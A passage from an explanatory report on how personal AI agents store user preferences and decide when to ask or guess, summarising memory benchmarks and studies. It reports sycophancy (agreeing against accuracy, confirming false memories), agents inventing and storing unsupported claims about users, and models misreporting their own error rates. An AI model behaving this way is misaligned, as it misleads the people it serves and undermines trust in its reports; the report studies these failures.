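- **Irrelevance:** the chatbot brings in personal details that the question doesn't call for, such as a love of cooking in an answer about web protocols.
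- **Sycophancy:** it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy, or confirms a memory of something that never happened.
- **Repetition:** it gives nearly the same answer to different questions because it keeps returning to the same memories.

The benchmark has 1,700 questions based on 20 users' long conversation histories. Adding memory lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%. On questions unrelated to anything in the user's history, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it, depending on the memory system. A chatbot without memory has no stored details to bring up, so its near-perfect score here is not a realistic target for a useful personal agent.

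Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model used them. The more effective ones improved over-personalisation scores by up to 20.0%, but lowered results by up to 8.5% on a separate test of how well the model used its memories to answer questions about past conversations. The gentler ones kept results on that test stable, but improved over-personalisation scores by at most 6.7%.

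*Mitigating Over-Personalization in Language Models via Structured Memory*, by Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, describes a simpler improvement, which is to sort the same memories by area of life. This reduced leakage of details between areas by about 8% on average across seven models and preserved the personalisation users wanted. But sorting alone can't solve the noodle problem, because the liking for hot food and the shared dinner both belong under food.

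Most of these tests score the text an agent writes, but *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that irrelevant memories also bias the settings agents choose when they use tools. A personal agent that applies a preference too broadly could therefore make the wrong booking, as well as write in the wrong tone.

### When people judge the result

Test designers usually decide in advance when a preference applies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study that let users decide instead. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model had written one answer in each pair with access to memories about the participant and the other without. After removing unreliable responses, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people.

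| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers selected questions for which memory made a large difference to the answer, so the results don't describe everyday use. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48.1% to 36.5%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it (59.5% to 30.7%). When ten people repeated their comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

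A language model acting as a judge predicted these users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and such automatic judges chose the answers with memory considerably more often than the users did. A simple statistical model trained on other users' judgements was right 72.8% of the time. Its predictions were based on the general quality of each answer as well as its use of memory, including whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the person. A developer who relies on an automatic judge to improve an agent may therefore train it to mention its user's preferences more often than the user would like.

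## In what form should an agent store what it has learned?

An agent that knows which seats the woman with the small son prefers can store this knowledge in at least five forms:

| Form | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|
| Raw history | Every message and booking, which the model rereads for each task |
| Retrieved excerpts | The same history cut into passages, of which the model reads the few that best match the task |
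| Written rules | "Window when her son is with her, otherwise aisle" |
| Code | A function that checks the passenger list and returns a seat |
| Changed weights | Slightly different numbers inside the model, which make the right seat a likelier choice |

An agent can combine these forms. The evidence from 2026 favours keeping the history as a source, writing short rules from it that the person can read, and adding code when a preference requires counting, looking something up or checking a result. Changing the model's weights seems least suitable for preferences the person may want to see or correct.

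### Histories and excerpts

A raw history can hold anything a person has said or done, including exceptions and reasons that a summary might leave out. The person can also read it, but few people will because it is so long. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 simulated users whose conversations with an agent over about 17 months averaged 314,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of two or three novels.

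Language models also tend to use long histories less well than short ones. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) reports results on PersonaMem, a test of whether an agent keeps up with a user's changing preferences. With the whole history in the prompt, the score was 42.2 out of 100 for histories of 32,000 tokens and 20.7 for 128,000. Retrieving only the relevant passages raised these scores to 52.4 and 38.0, but the score was still lower for the longer histories.

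Excerpts let the person see which passages the agent relied on, but they fail when the search misses the passage that matters. The usual search looks for text similar in meaning to the request, so a search based on "Book me a flight to Lisbon" may not find a complaint from March that a child couldn't see out. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) found that when requests gave some context, retrieval raised GPT-5's average score from 58.8 with the full history to 64.9, but lowered it from 40.7 to 29.6 when they gave none.

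### Notes and records

Written rules can express a default, an exception and a reason, and the woman could read and correct a page of them in a minute. Their weakness is that a model has to write them, and may leave out what later turns out to matter. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, compared free-form notes with three other formats on 48 invented histories, asking 160 factual questions about each. Two small models answered from the following material:

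| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 71.2% | 91.1% |
| Retrieved excerpts | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Free-form notes | 37.6% | 47.2% |
| Records with fixed fields | 84.6% | 98.8% |

Missing or garbled facts accounted for about 80% of the notes' shortfall. The excerpts did badly because a fairly basic search found the necessary passage only about 60% of the time. Providing the whole history worked better than retrieval here, unlike on PersonaMem, perhaps because the histories fit comfortably into the models' context windows.

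The records did best, but Goyal and Ray had designed their fields around the kinds of events in the histories. An agent learning about a real person wouldn't know in advance which fields it needs. If someone chooses window seats because of who they are travelling with, a booking record with a field for the seat but none for the companion would omit the reason for the choice.

How well notes work also depends on which model wrote them. Qwen was 13.3 points less accurate with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama was 9.9 points more accurate with Qwen's. Changing the model had almost no effect on the fixed records. Rewriting inherited notes without the original history never restored the new model to 90% of its normal accuracy. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of the 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76, but Llama reached its output limit every time. Goyal and Ray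 therefore recommend keeping an encrypted copy of the history where policy allows, with limited access and a schedule for deleting it.

A rule also needs a status, such as current or retracted. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory that marks a retracted preference instead of deleting it. The agent can then recognise the unwanted preference when it appears in different words, which it couldn't do if it had deleted the entry.

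### Code

*User as Code* (Li, 2026) describes a system that turns conversations into Python records and rules. In one example, a user's passport expires on 18 February 2025 and she has booked a trip to Tokyo for 15 January. A rule calculates that the dates are 34 days apart and raises an alert because this is fewer than 180. The rule runs whenever the records change, so she gets the alert without having to ask about her passport.

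Code is also good at counting. On questions such as how many international trips someone took last year, Li's system was right 99% of the time, compared with 43% and 6% for two systems that retrieve excerpts. A few excerpts aren't enough to count every trip. However, a model that could run Python on all the original records scored 100%, so the advantage came from computing the answer, not from how Li's system stores the records. Its storage format mainly saved money, recovering its cost after three to eleven questions about the same user.

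A check also relies on correct records. In another of Li's examples, the system warns a patient about amoxicillin because it has labelled both the drug and her allergy "penicillin". If it had mislabelled the drug, the check would have run without an error and missed the conflict. Many preferences, such as wanting to sound warmer with old friends, have no exact test. And people who don't program would need a plain-language version of each rule, or a way to try it on a few examples.

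### Changed weights

Training can teach a model things that are hard to put into words, such as the rhythm of someone's emails. But the same weights serve millions of people, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that they contain no mechanism for telling those people apart. Developers can instead train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each person.

An adapter is still hard to inspect. Piskala (2026) argues in *MAPLE* that people can see, correct and delete what an agent stores as text, but can't see what it stores in weights. The woman couldn't open an adapter and correct what it had learned about her son when he started to prefer the aisle. Further training can also overwrite what the adapter learned earlier, and a new model will usually need a new adapter.

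### Three sources of error

Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, study how far an agent can adapt to one person while its model stays fixed. They define the remaining gap as the difference in expected violations between the actual agent and an ideal one, and divide it into three parts:

- *Approximation error* is the gap between the ideal agent and the best harness of the available type. If a harness can only add text to the prompt and the model can't add up reliably, no wording will give a dependable running total.
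- *Generalisation error* is the gap between that best harness and the one that best fits the feedback so far. After 20 trips without her son, "always book the aisle" would fit the woman's feedback perfectly.
- *Optimisation error* is the gap between the harness that best fits the feedback and the one the agent actually produces. For example, an agent might turn a complaint about a missing signature into a rule that demands the user's full name.

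The researchers ran three experiments, one on each error, in a set of simulated apps where a program checked whether the agent followed each preference. All three used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger models.

In the first experiment, stating a preference was enough for simple instructions. The violation rate fell from 1.00 to 0.00 for signing text messages with the user's first name, and from 1.00 to 0.07 for a fixed format for payment notes. Three other preferences were harder:

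| Preference | Stated in the prompt | Stated, with failed attempts rejected | Computed outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End each text with a number based on its length | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Pay with the user's habitual card | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| End the payment note with the total paid to that person so far | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the habitual card, the stated rule apparently didn't name the card. There were four or five to choose from, so guessing would have failed 75% to 80% of the time, about as often as the model did. The code tracked how often the user had accepted each card in 20 earlier payments and gave the model the name of the card with the highest rate. Giving the model the full payment log also helped, but not reliably.

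Gan and colleagues explain the contrast with a theorem. They assume that text in the prompt only changes how likely the model is to use each behaviour it already has, and does so in the same way for every task. Under that assumption, text can only produce mixtures of those behaviours, whereas code can produce other policies because it alters the action itself. The experiment supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the researchers classed a preference as hard only if Haiku often violated it even when it was clearly stated. A stronger model would probably follow some of the same preferences reliably.

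### How many rules to keep

The second experiment varied the number of statements in the agent's memory. A model had written these statements after earlier complaints. The agent had eight preferences to follow, such as greeting people in texts and keeping payments private. With no statements, it violated about 77% of the applicable preferences. With ten, it violated 20%, but with 20 to 150 the rate rose to between 25% and 27%. Every statement concerned one of the eight preferences, so irrelevant material can't explain the rise.

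To show how a longer memory could do harm, Gan and colleagues consider *d* yes-or-no preferences that come up equally often. The agent stores *L* statements and divides *n* pieces of feedback equally among them. Each piece is correct with probability ½ + *γ*, and the agent goes with the majority. For *L* up to *d*, the expected gap from the ideal agent is then at most

(*d* − *L*)/*d* + *L* × *e*^(−2*γ*²⌊*n*/*L*⌋)

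where ⌊*n*/*L*⌋ is *n*/*L* rounded down. The first term is the share of preferences that the agent hasn't stored. The second limits the probability that at least one stored statement is wrong. With *d* = 20, *n* = 200 and *γ* = 0.3, the bound is lowest at eight statements:

| Statements stored | Preferences not stored | Limit on the risk of any error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.004 | 0.75 |
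| 8 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.31 | 3.31 |

The table illustrates a tradeoff, because each extra statement covers another preference but leaves less evidence for the others. It doesn't predict how well the agent would perform. A violation rate can't exceed 1, so the bounds in the last two rows don't limit it. The bound is so loose because it adds up the risks for all the statements and treats one wrong statement as if the agent had violated every preference. If each wrong statement counts only against its own preference, the same assumptions give a violation rate of at most about 0.60 for eight statements and 0.17 for 20, so storing all 20 would be best.

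The bound doesn't explain the experiment very well either. The agent had collected its statements beforehand, so lengthening the memory didn't leave less evidence for each one. After the eighth line, each added line only restated a preference already in the memory. Some of these restatements may have been less accurate, or the model may have handled the longer list less well. Either would be a reason to merge duplicates.

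### Memories that update themselves

In the third experiment, the agent revised its own memory after complaints about its work on 24 tasks. It violated 0.881 of the applicable preferences without a memory and 0.071 with all five preferences stated clearly. Gan and colleagues adapted four published methods for updating the memory. The best two, one that kept a list of short entries and one that replaced old entries on the same subject, ended with violation rates near 0.48. A method that turned complaints into automatic checks ended near 0.57, and one that kept only the agent's last three reflections did little better than no memory.

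However, the complaints were incomplete for two of the five preferences. They mentioned that a payment note lacked a category tag or initials but didn't include the required wording. An agent that mastered the other three preferences and always failed on these two would score 0.40 if all five came up equally often. Much of the remaining gap may therefore be due to missing information. But poor updating also contributed, because an agent that rewrote its whole memory each time ended at about 0.78 even when the complaints included the full correction.

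Another theorem concerns an update procedure that would go on changing even the memory that best fits the feedback. Under the researchers' assumptions, the expected optimisation error then stays at or above

*μβ*² / (2(1 + *ρ*)²)

however much feedback arrives. Here *β* is the size of the unwanted change, *μ* measures how quickly violations increase as the memory moves away from the best one, and *ρ* limits how much of the difference between two memories survives an update. Doubling the unwanted change quadruples this minimum. The theorem assumes that the bias persists, so it doesn't establish that all self-updating agents have one.

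### Knowing a preference and acting on it

An agent can recall a preference and still fail to act on it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 memory systems on 1,000 preferences of invented people. For a pollen allergy, for example, they asked the agent whether the user had any seasonal allergies, and in a separate session asked it to plan a spring picnic. Even the best systems acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall, and health preferences fared worst. The test was somewhat strict, since an answer passed only if it reflected the preference better than the same model's answer without memory.

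The form of the memory greatly affected how often the agent acted on the preferences it recalled. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% of them when it read the whole history, but 54.6% when it used Mem0, which extracts short facts. In 722 cases, the agent with Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it. Supplying the original conversation solved 30.7% of these cases, stating the preference outright solved another 53.0%, and the remaining 16.2% still failed. Models may therefore fail to act on a preference buried in a conversation, even though they over-apply preferences from a short list.

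Checking the agent's work can help with the cases that remain. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took 29 preferences from real corrections of coding agents, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing. Six models followed 31.6% of them on average without a reminder and 55.0% with a full list of written rules. Compliance was about the same (54.0%) when the models saw only the relevant rules, but rose to 70.1% when their work was also checked against those rules.

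Their system, TellOnce, learns such rules from corrections. It writes a program to check rules that can be tested exactly, and uses a second call to a language model to check those that need judgement. If the check finds a violation, the agent must revise its work. If no reliable check exists, the rule stays in the prompt as advice. In one test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 39.2% of the applicable preferences with TellOnce and 81.5% with the next best method, and did its tasks about equally well. The checking method that Gan and colleagues tested was a simplified version of TellOnce that could only compare text, which may be one reason it did less well.

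### What to store

What is worth storing depends on the person. In and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is developing recipes over many months and asks about travel only now and then, and Bob, who is planning his honeymoon and sometimes needs a quick recipe. An agent with limited memory should keep the recipe conversations for Alice and the travel ones for Bob.

PerMem-Bench tests this idea with the 20 simulated users mentioned earlier. When the agent knew exactly which conversations belonged to long-term projects and stored only those, it retained considerably more of what it would need later. When a language model had to identify those conversations, the best method barely improved on treating every conversation alike, and two simpler methods did worse. The best method also kept treating conversations as part of a project after the project had ended.

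PerMem-Bench may make selective storage look safer than it is, because its one-off conversations contain nothing that the agent will need later. A real user may mention a peanut allergy only once, while asking for help with an email. Since text takes up little disk space, an agent can leave such a conversation out of its working memory and still keep it in the raw history, where a later search might find it.

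### Facts the person never supplied

Some of what an agent stores about a person may have come from the agent itself. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people. The models did six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing their home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the facts supported each claim about the person. Its judgments matched a human annotator's for 95% of a sample of 400 claims.

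On average, 41.6% of the claims lacked adequate support. Most of these were inventions, and about a quarter were stereotypes, such as assuming that a software engineer has a modern, functional flat. The rate ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3 8B. It was much higher when the models described the home (57.8%) than when they chose the gift (27.0%).

Nobody can describe a flat from three facts about its owner without making something up, so these figures don't show that the models believed two-fifths of a user's profile without evidence. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer and give their evidence, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. The danger is that an agent invents a detail to complete one task, stores it and later treats it as a fact. For example, an agent might make up a claim in a job application that its principal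 led a team, and later decline an invitation to a course for new managers because it thinks she already has experience.

In a small pilot with two invented people, the models kept notes over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The notes still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after one of the people described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to keep earlier entries, which probably made the problem worse.

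Models' own reports of how often they make unsupported claims are a poor basis for choosing between them. Qwen3 8B reported the lowest rate (13.0%) but had the highest judged rate. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between reported and judged rates was −0.60, although the relationship is uncertain with so few models. The reports were more useful for identifying the weaker answers from a single model.

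Sun and colleagues recommend giving each entry a provenance label that records whether the person stated it, the agent inferred it from evidence, or the agent generated it without evidence. An inference should include a link to its source. If the entry "prefers window seats" links to two flights a woman took with her son, she can see what the agent misunderstood. In and colleagues suggest that users could approve new entries before the agent stores them. With provenance labels, users could review only the agent's guesses.

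## When should an agent ask instead of guessing?

An agent can't find some details in records of a person's past, such as the dates of a trip they have just decided to take. It can infer other details, such as which credit card the person would use for theatre tickets, but not with certainty. In both cases, the agent can guess or ask. Guessing risks a mistake, and asking takes up some of the time the agent is supposed to save.

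Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong act costs the person *L*, and answering a question costs them *q*. Guessing then costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. Asking costs *q*, as long as the person answers correctly and the agent follows the answer. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *q*

which is the same as asking when *p* is below 1 − *q*/*L*.

Asking and guessing wrong can both be measured in minutes of the person's time. Suppose a question takes half a minute. If moving a charge to the right card takes five minutes, the agent should ask when it is less than 90% sure. If a wrong flight would make the person lose 500 minutes, the agent should ask when it is less than 99.9% sure. If a mistake takes only a few seconds to fix, the agent should never ask.

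One answer can settle several decisions. At 95% confidence, asking about the card isn't worthwhile for a single purchase, because the expected loss from guessing is only 0.25 minutes. But if the agent will make ten such purchases before the person checks their statement, the expected loss rises to 2.5 minutes, and asking once would take less time.

People also sometimes answer wrongly. If an answer is right with probability *a*, the agent should ask only when (*a* − *p*) × *L* > *q*. An agent that is 97% sure about the card gains nothing by asking someone who taps the right one 95% of the time.

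### Acts that can be undone

An agent can often take actions that the person can undo, such as saving an email as a draft or booking a room with free cancellation. Suppose an airline cancels a woman's flight at 3 a.m., and seats on other flights are selling fast. Her agent is 90% sure she would want the morning flight. Waking her would be as bad for her as losing 30 minutes, and a wrong ticket she can't change would be as bad as losing 500 minutes. With a refundable ticket, she would need five minutes to correct a mistake, and she would catch 98% of mistakes in time.

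| Option | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | 0.1 × 500 = 50 |
| Wake her and ask | 30 |
| Buy a refundable ticket and tell her in the morning | 0.1 × (0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 500) ≈ 1.5 |

The refundable ticket is clearly the best choice at night, unless it costs a lot more. During the day, when a question takes half a minute, the agent should ask. A reversible act is also less useful if the person doesn't check what the agent has done. If the woman caught only half of the mistakes, she would lose about 25 minutes on average with the refundable ticket, nearly as much as from being woken up.

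### Thresholds from the 1990s

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described two programs that learned to handle a user's email and calendar by watching the user. When a meeting invitation arrived, the calendar program found the most similar past situations and predicted that the user would respond the same way. It assigned the prediction higher confidence when those situations closely matched the new one and the user had done the same thing in most of them.

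The program suggested an action to the user when its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, and acted without asking when its confidence was above a higher "do-it" threshold. It could list the actions it had taken on its own in a report. Users set both thresholds for each type of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. The researchers tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of simulated meeting problems. The agents' confidence became high for most correct predictions and low for almost all wrong ones, though Maes and Kozierok expected learning to take longer with real users, who are less consistent.

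Six years later, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* showed how to calculate such thresholds from the benefits and drawbacks of each option. His program, LookOut, read each email that a user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The simple rule doesn't include doing nothing because it covers errands the person has already requested, whereas LookOut also had to decide whether to offer help.

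Horvitz gave each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted a value from 0 to 1. These values are made up for illustration:

| What the program does | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

The program weights the two columns by their probabilities and picks the row with the highest expected value. With these numbers, it should do nothing if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 22%, ask if it is between 22% and 89%, and fill in the appointment if it is above 89%.

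The right thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window is more disruptive to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should need more confidence before it acts. It should need less when the user is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help may be worse. LookOut could also act less precisely when it was unsure. For example, if it couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

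### What the rule takes for granted

The agent's confidence has to be calibrated, so that when it is 90% sure, it is right about 90% of the time. The calendar program's confidence instead measured how similar and consistent the past cases were. Miscalibration matters most when a mistake would be serious. If an agent believes it is 99.9% sure about a flight but is right only 95% of the time, not asking saves its principal half a minute but loses them 25 minutes on average. Such errors are also hard to detect, because few people take enough flights to reveal them. An agent that is right 99% of the time still has a 5% chance of making 300 correct bookings in a row.

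The agent also has to know how much a mistake would cost, which depends on the person. Arriving a day late may hardly matter at the start of a long holiday, but it would be a disaster for the best man at a wedding. Estimating *L* therefore takes some of the same subjective common sense as estimating what the person wants. (People may also want to approve certain acts however sure the agent is, but that concerns its authority, not its confidence.)

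Finally, the agent can apply the rule only to decisions it notices. If a travel site has already filled in a departure date, the agent may confirm the booking without considering how likely that date is to be right. Making the agent better at estimating *p* would not help in this case, because it never makes an estimate.

### What to infer and what to ask

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell these cases apart. The benchmark, released in October 2026, simulates the phone of a fictional person called Jordan Avery, with 26 apps and a log of 3,051 past events, such as payments, messages and workouts. The agent reads the log, then works through 130 requests that leave out personal details, tapping and typing on the simulated phone. It can send questions to a language model that plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

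The researchers labelled each missing detail as inferable if the agent can work it out from the log, and as ask-only if only Jordan can supply it. When Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the restaurant is inferable from past reservations, but the time and the number of guests are ask-only. The average task has about two inferable details and 0.9 ask-only ones.

An agent completes a task only if it carries out every required action and gets every personal detail right. In the table, recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of its requests for information that revealed a new ask-only detail.

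| Model | Tasks completed | Required actions done | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
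| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best of the seven agents. It could operate the phone well, but it completed fewer than half of the tasks and asked about just 44% of the things only Jordan knew. It sent about one message for every three tasks, and the others sent fewer.

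Guessing sometimes worked. Kimi K3 asked about only 15.9% of the ask-only details but got 39.3% of them right. The two figures are averaged slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Guessing might work more often in real life, because the researchers chose answers that differed from the apps' default settings where they could. If someone wants a table for two and the app suggests a table for two, the agent can get the booking right without asking.

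Low precision isn't always a sign of poor judgement either. Ning and colleagues count any question about an inferable detail as unnecessary because the answer is in the log, but whether to ask also depends on how well the agent can read the log. Claude Opus 5 got about 24% of these details wrong. If it could not tell which ones, a half-minute question would be worth asking whenever a mistake would waste more than about two minutes.

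### Four ways to get a detail wrong

Ning and colleagues went through every failed task of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B by hand. They sorted the errors about personal details by where the answer was and whether the agent had noticed that it needed one:

| | Agent didn't notice the detail | Agent noticed the detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask-only** | *Silent default*: Jordan asks for a round trip without giving dates, and the agent books the dates that the app has filled in | *Silent guess*: Jordan wants a ride "with friends", and the agent assumes a group of at most four when there are five |
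| **Inferable** | *Missed inference*: Jordan usually sits at the bar in a Japanese pub, but the agent books a table there with no seating preference | *Wrong inference*: the agent starts recording a run as Jordan's usual morning workout, although Jordan switched to cycling a month ago |

At least one of these errors occurred in 89% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures and 84% of Qwen3.8-27B's.

The ask-or-guess rule can't prevent the silent default, because the agent treats the date on the screen as a fact and never weighs asking against guessing. A silent guess is a more ordinary mistake. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning and then decided against it, which suggests that it was overconfident or underestimated the loss from a wrong guess.

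Agents asked more questions when something visibly went wrong. In 13 tasks, Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, for example because a shop had run out of it. The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in these tasks as overall, and all seven got more of the ask-only details right. When an item is out of stock, it is obvious that someone has to make a decision, which is easy to miss when a date is already filled in.

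Some agents still mishandled out-of-stock items. When Jordan wanted the same ribeye steak as last time and the shop had none, one agent tried ten different searches for it, though Jordan would have accepted a strip steak from another shop.

### Asking before starting

Ning and colleagues tried a simple remedy on two of the models. Before starting a task, the agent had to read the request and the log, list the details it couldn't determine from the log, and ask about them.

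| | Claude Sonnet 5 | With clarification phase | Qwen3.8-27B | With clarification phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Ask-only details right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Inferable details right | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

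Claude Sonnet 5 completed more tasks with the clarification phase than Claude Opus 5 did without it. Looking for gaps in advance evidently helps with silent defaults, because the agent has to consider the dates before an app can fill them in.

The phase also produced many unnecessary questions. The recall and precision figures imply that, per 100 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 made roughly 140 more requests for information and completed about 15 more tasks. That is nine or ten extra requests for each additional success. If each request takes the user half a minute to answer, they add up to about five minutes, which is worthwhile for booking a flight but not for ordering lunch. The extra questions also didn't help Claude Sonnet 5 with the inferable details, so it apparently wasn't using them to check its weakest inferences.

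Qwen3.8-27B got about 35% of the inferable details right without any history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events from the log. Giving it the full log added nothing further. With more history, it asked fewer questions, and a larger share of them were necessary. But its recall dropped from 33.6% to 21.2%, so it also stopped asking about some things that only Jordan knew. Knowing a lot about Jordan's past trips may make a guess about the next one seem safer than it is.

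### When asking isn't enough

In *iPrefBench*, the agents' questions were almost always clear and answerable, but an agent can still misuse the answer to a good question. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 tasks in simulated apps, without any history of the user's preferences. The agents had to contact the user when a request was ambiguous or impossible, or when an action needed approval. In one task, a man's brother has sent him money to buy some things online, but the amount doesn't match the total price. The agent should point out the mismatch, because the brother is forgetful and has left a paper shredder off his list.

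The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, a slightly stricter measure because it also requires the agent to have asked every necessary question. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% when it received all of the user's answers in advance and 12.8% when the user refused to answer. Most of the difficulty therefore came from getting the information from the user and using it, and much less from operating the apps.

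Agents that asked more questions didn't necessarily do better. Some asked vague questions, forgot the original instructions after getting a reply, or sent several questions at once and mixed up the answers.

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on simulated Android phones, this time with logs of the user's past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 44.2% of the tasks that depended on personal preferences and asked 0.4 questions per task. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions but completed only about 30% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still should have asked more, since two-thirds of its failures on these tasks came from insufficient clarification.

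*KnowU-Bench* also includes LookOut's problem of deciding whether to help without being asked. In 60% of its failures on this problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened when it should have done nothing, and in 20% it did nothing when the user would have wanted help. The same model can therefore ask too rarely about assigned tasks and also be too quick to start tasks nobody requested.

An agent can sometimes find missing information without asking the user. If someone likes to eat outdoors when it is dry, for example, the agent can check the forecast. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included tasks in which the agent had to notice that a preference depended on an unknown circumstance, then ask the user or look it up. Claude models averaged 27.4 out of 100 on these tasks and 46.0 on the other personalised tasks, while DeepSeek models averaged 27.8 and 44.1. These tasks may also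 have been harder in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the failure to notice. Even when given the user's true preferences, both families of models failed about half of the benchmark's tasks.

### The burden of questions

The simulated users in these benchmarks never get tired of answering, so the results are little help in estimating *q*. At the rate of the clarification phase in *iPrefBench*, someone who gave 20 tasks a day to Claude Sonnet 5 would get about 27 messages from it, up from about five.

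Each question probably burdens the user more as the number of questions grows. For *ProPerSim*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 353 people about what matters in a home assistant that makes unprompted suggestions. They dropped the criteria that fewer than half of the respondents considered necessary. The remaining criteria included how often the assistant speaks up, its timing, its manner and whether its suggestions suit the person.

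The researchers then had language models play 32 users who rated an assistant on these four criteria. As the assistant learned from the ratings, it cut its suggestions from 24 an hour to about six, and its average score rose from 2.2 to about 3.3 out of 4. The design explains part of this result, since a quarter of the score depended on how often the assistant made suggestions. The experiment also tested suggestions rather than questions, and questions at least help with something the person has requested.

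Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. For example, cookie consent banners appear all over the web, and people mostly ignore them.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure, a mistake wastes six minutes and a question takes half a minute. Guessing would waste 0.6 minutes on average, so asking is worthwhile if the person always answers correctly. If they start tapping "yes" without reading and answer correctly only 98% of the time, asking saves just 0.48 minutes, which is less than the question takes, so the agent should guess. Asking too often therefore wastes the person's time and makes the agent's more important questions less useful.

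Asking a question at a better time can make it less disruptive. Horvitz found that people needed more time with long emails before they were ready for help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user was too busy to respond, LookOut withdrew the question after a while. A personal agent could save its minor questions for one message in the evening and interrupt only for decisions that can't wait.

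People also differ in how many interruptions they will tolerate, so they may want to set the threshold themselves. Both LookOut and Lumière, the research project from which Microsoft developed its Office Assistant, let them do this. According to *Making Agents Less Annoying*, Lumière had a "volume control" that let users adjust how likely they had to be to need help before the program offered it.

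## Can people state their own common sense in advance?

An agent that has decided to ask still needs a question the person can answer. "Where would you like to eat tonight?" is easy, but "When should I lock your office?" is harder because the answer has to be a rule that covers situations the person hasn't thought about yet.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", which is a reason to doubt that people can answer such questions. People can perform a skill or make a fine distinction without being able to describe how they do it. A cyclist leans into a bend at the right angle but can't say what the angle is. Kearns's door habits are tacit in a weaker sense, since he could describe and explain several of them. He would probably find it much harder to list every exception he would make.

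### Four identical pairs of stockings

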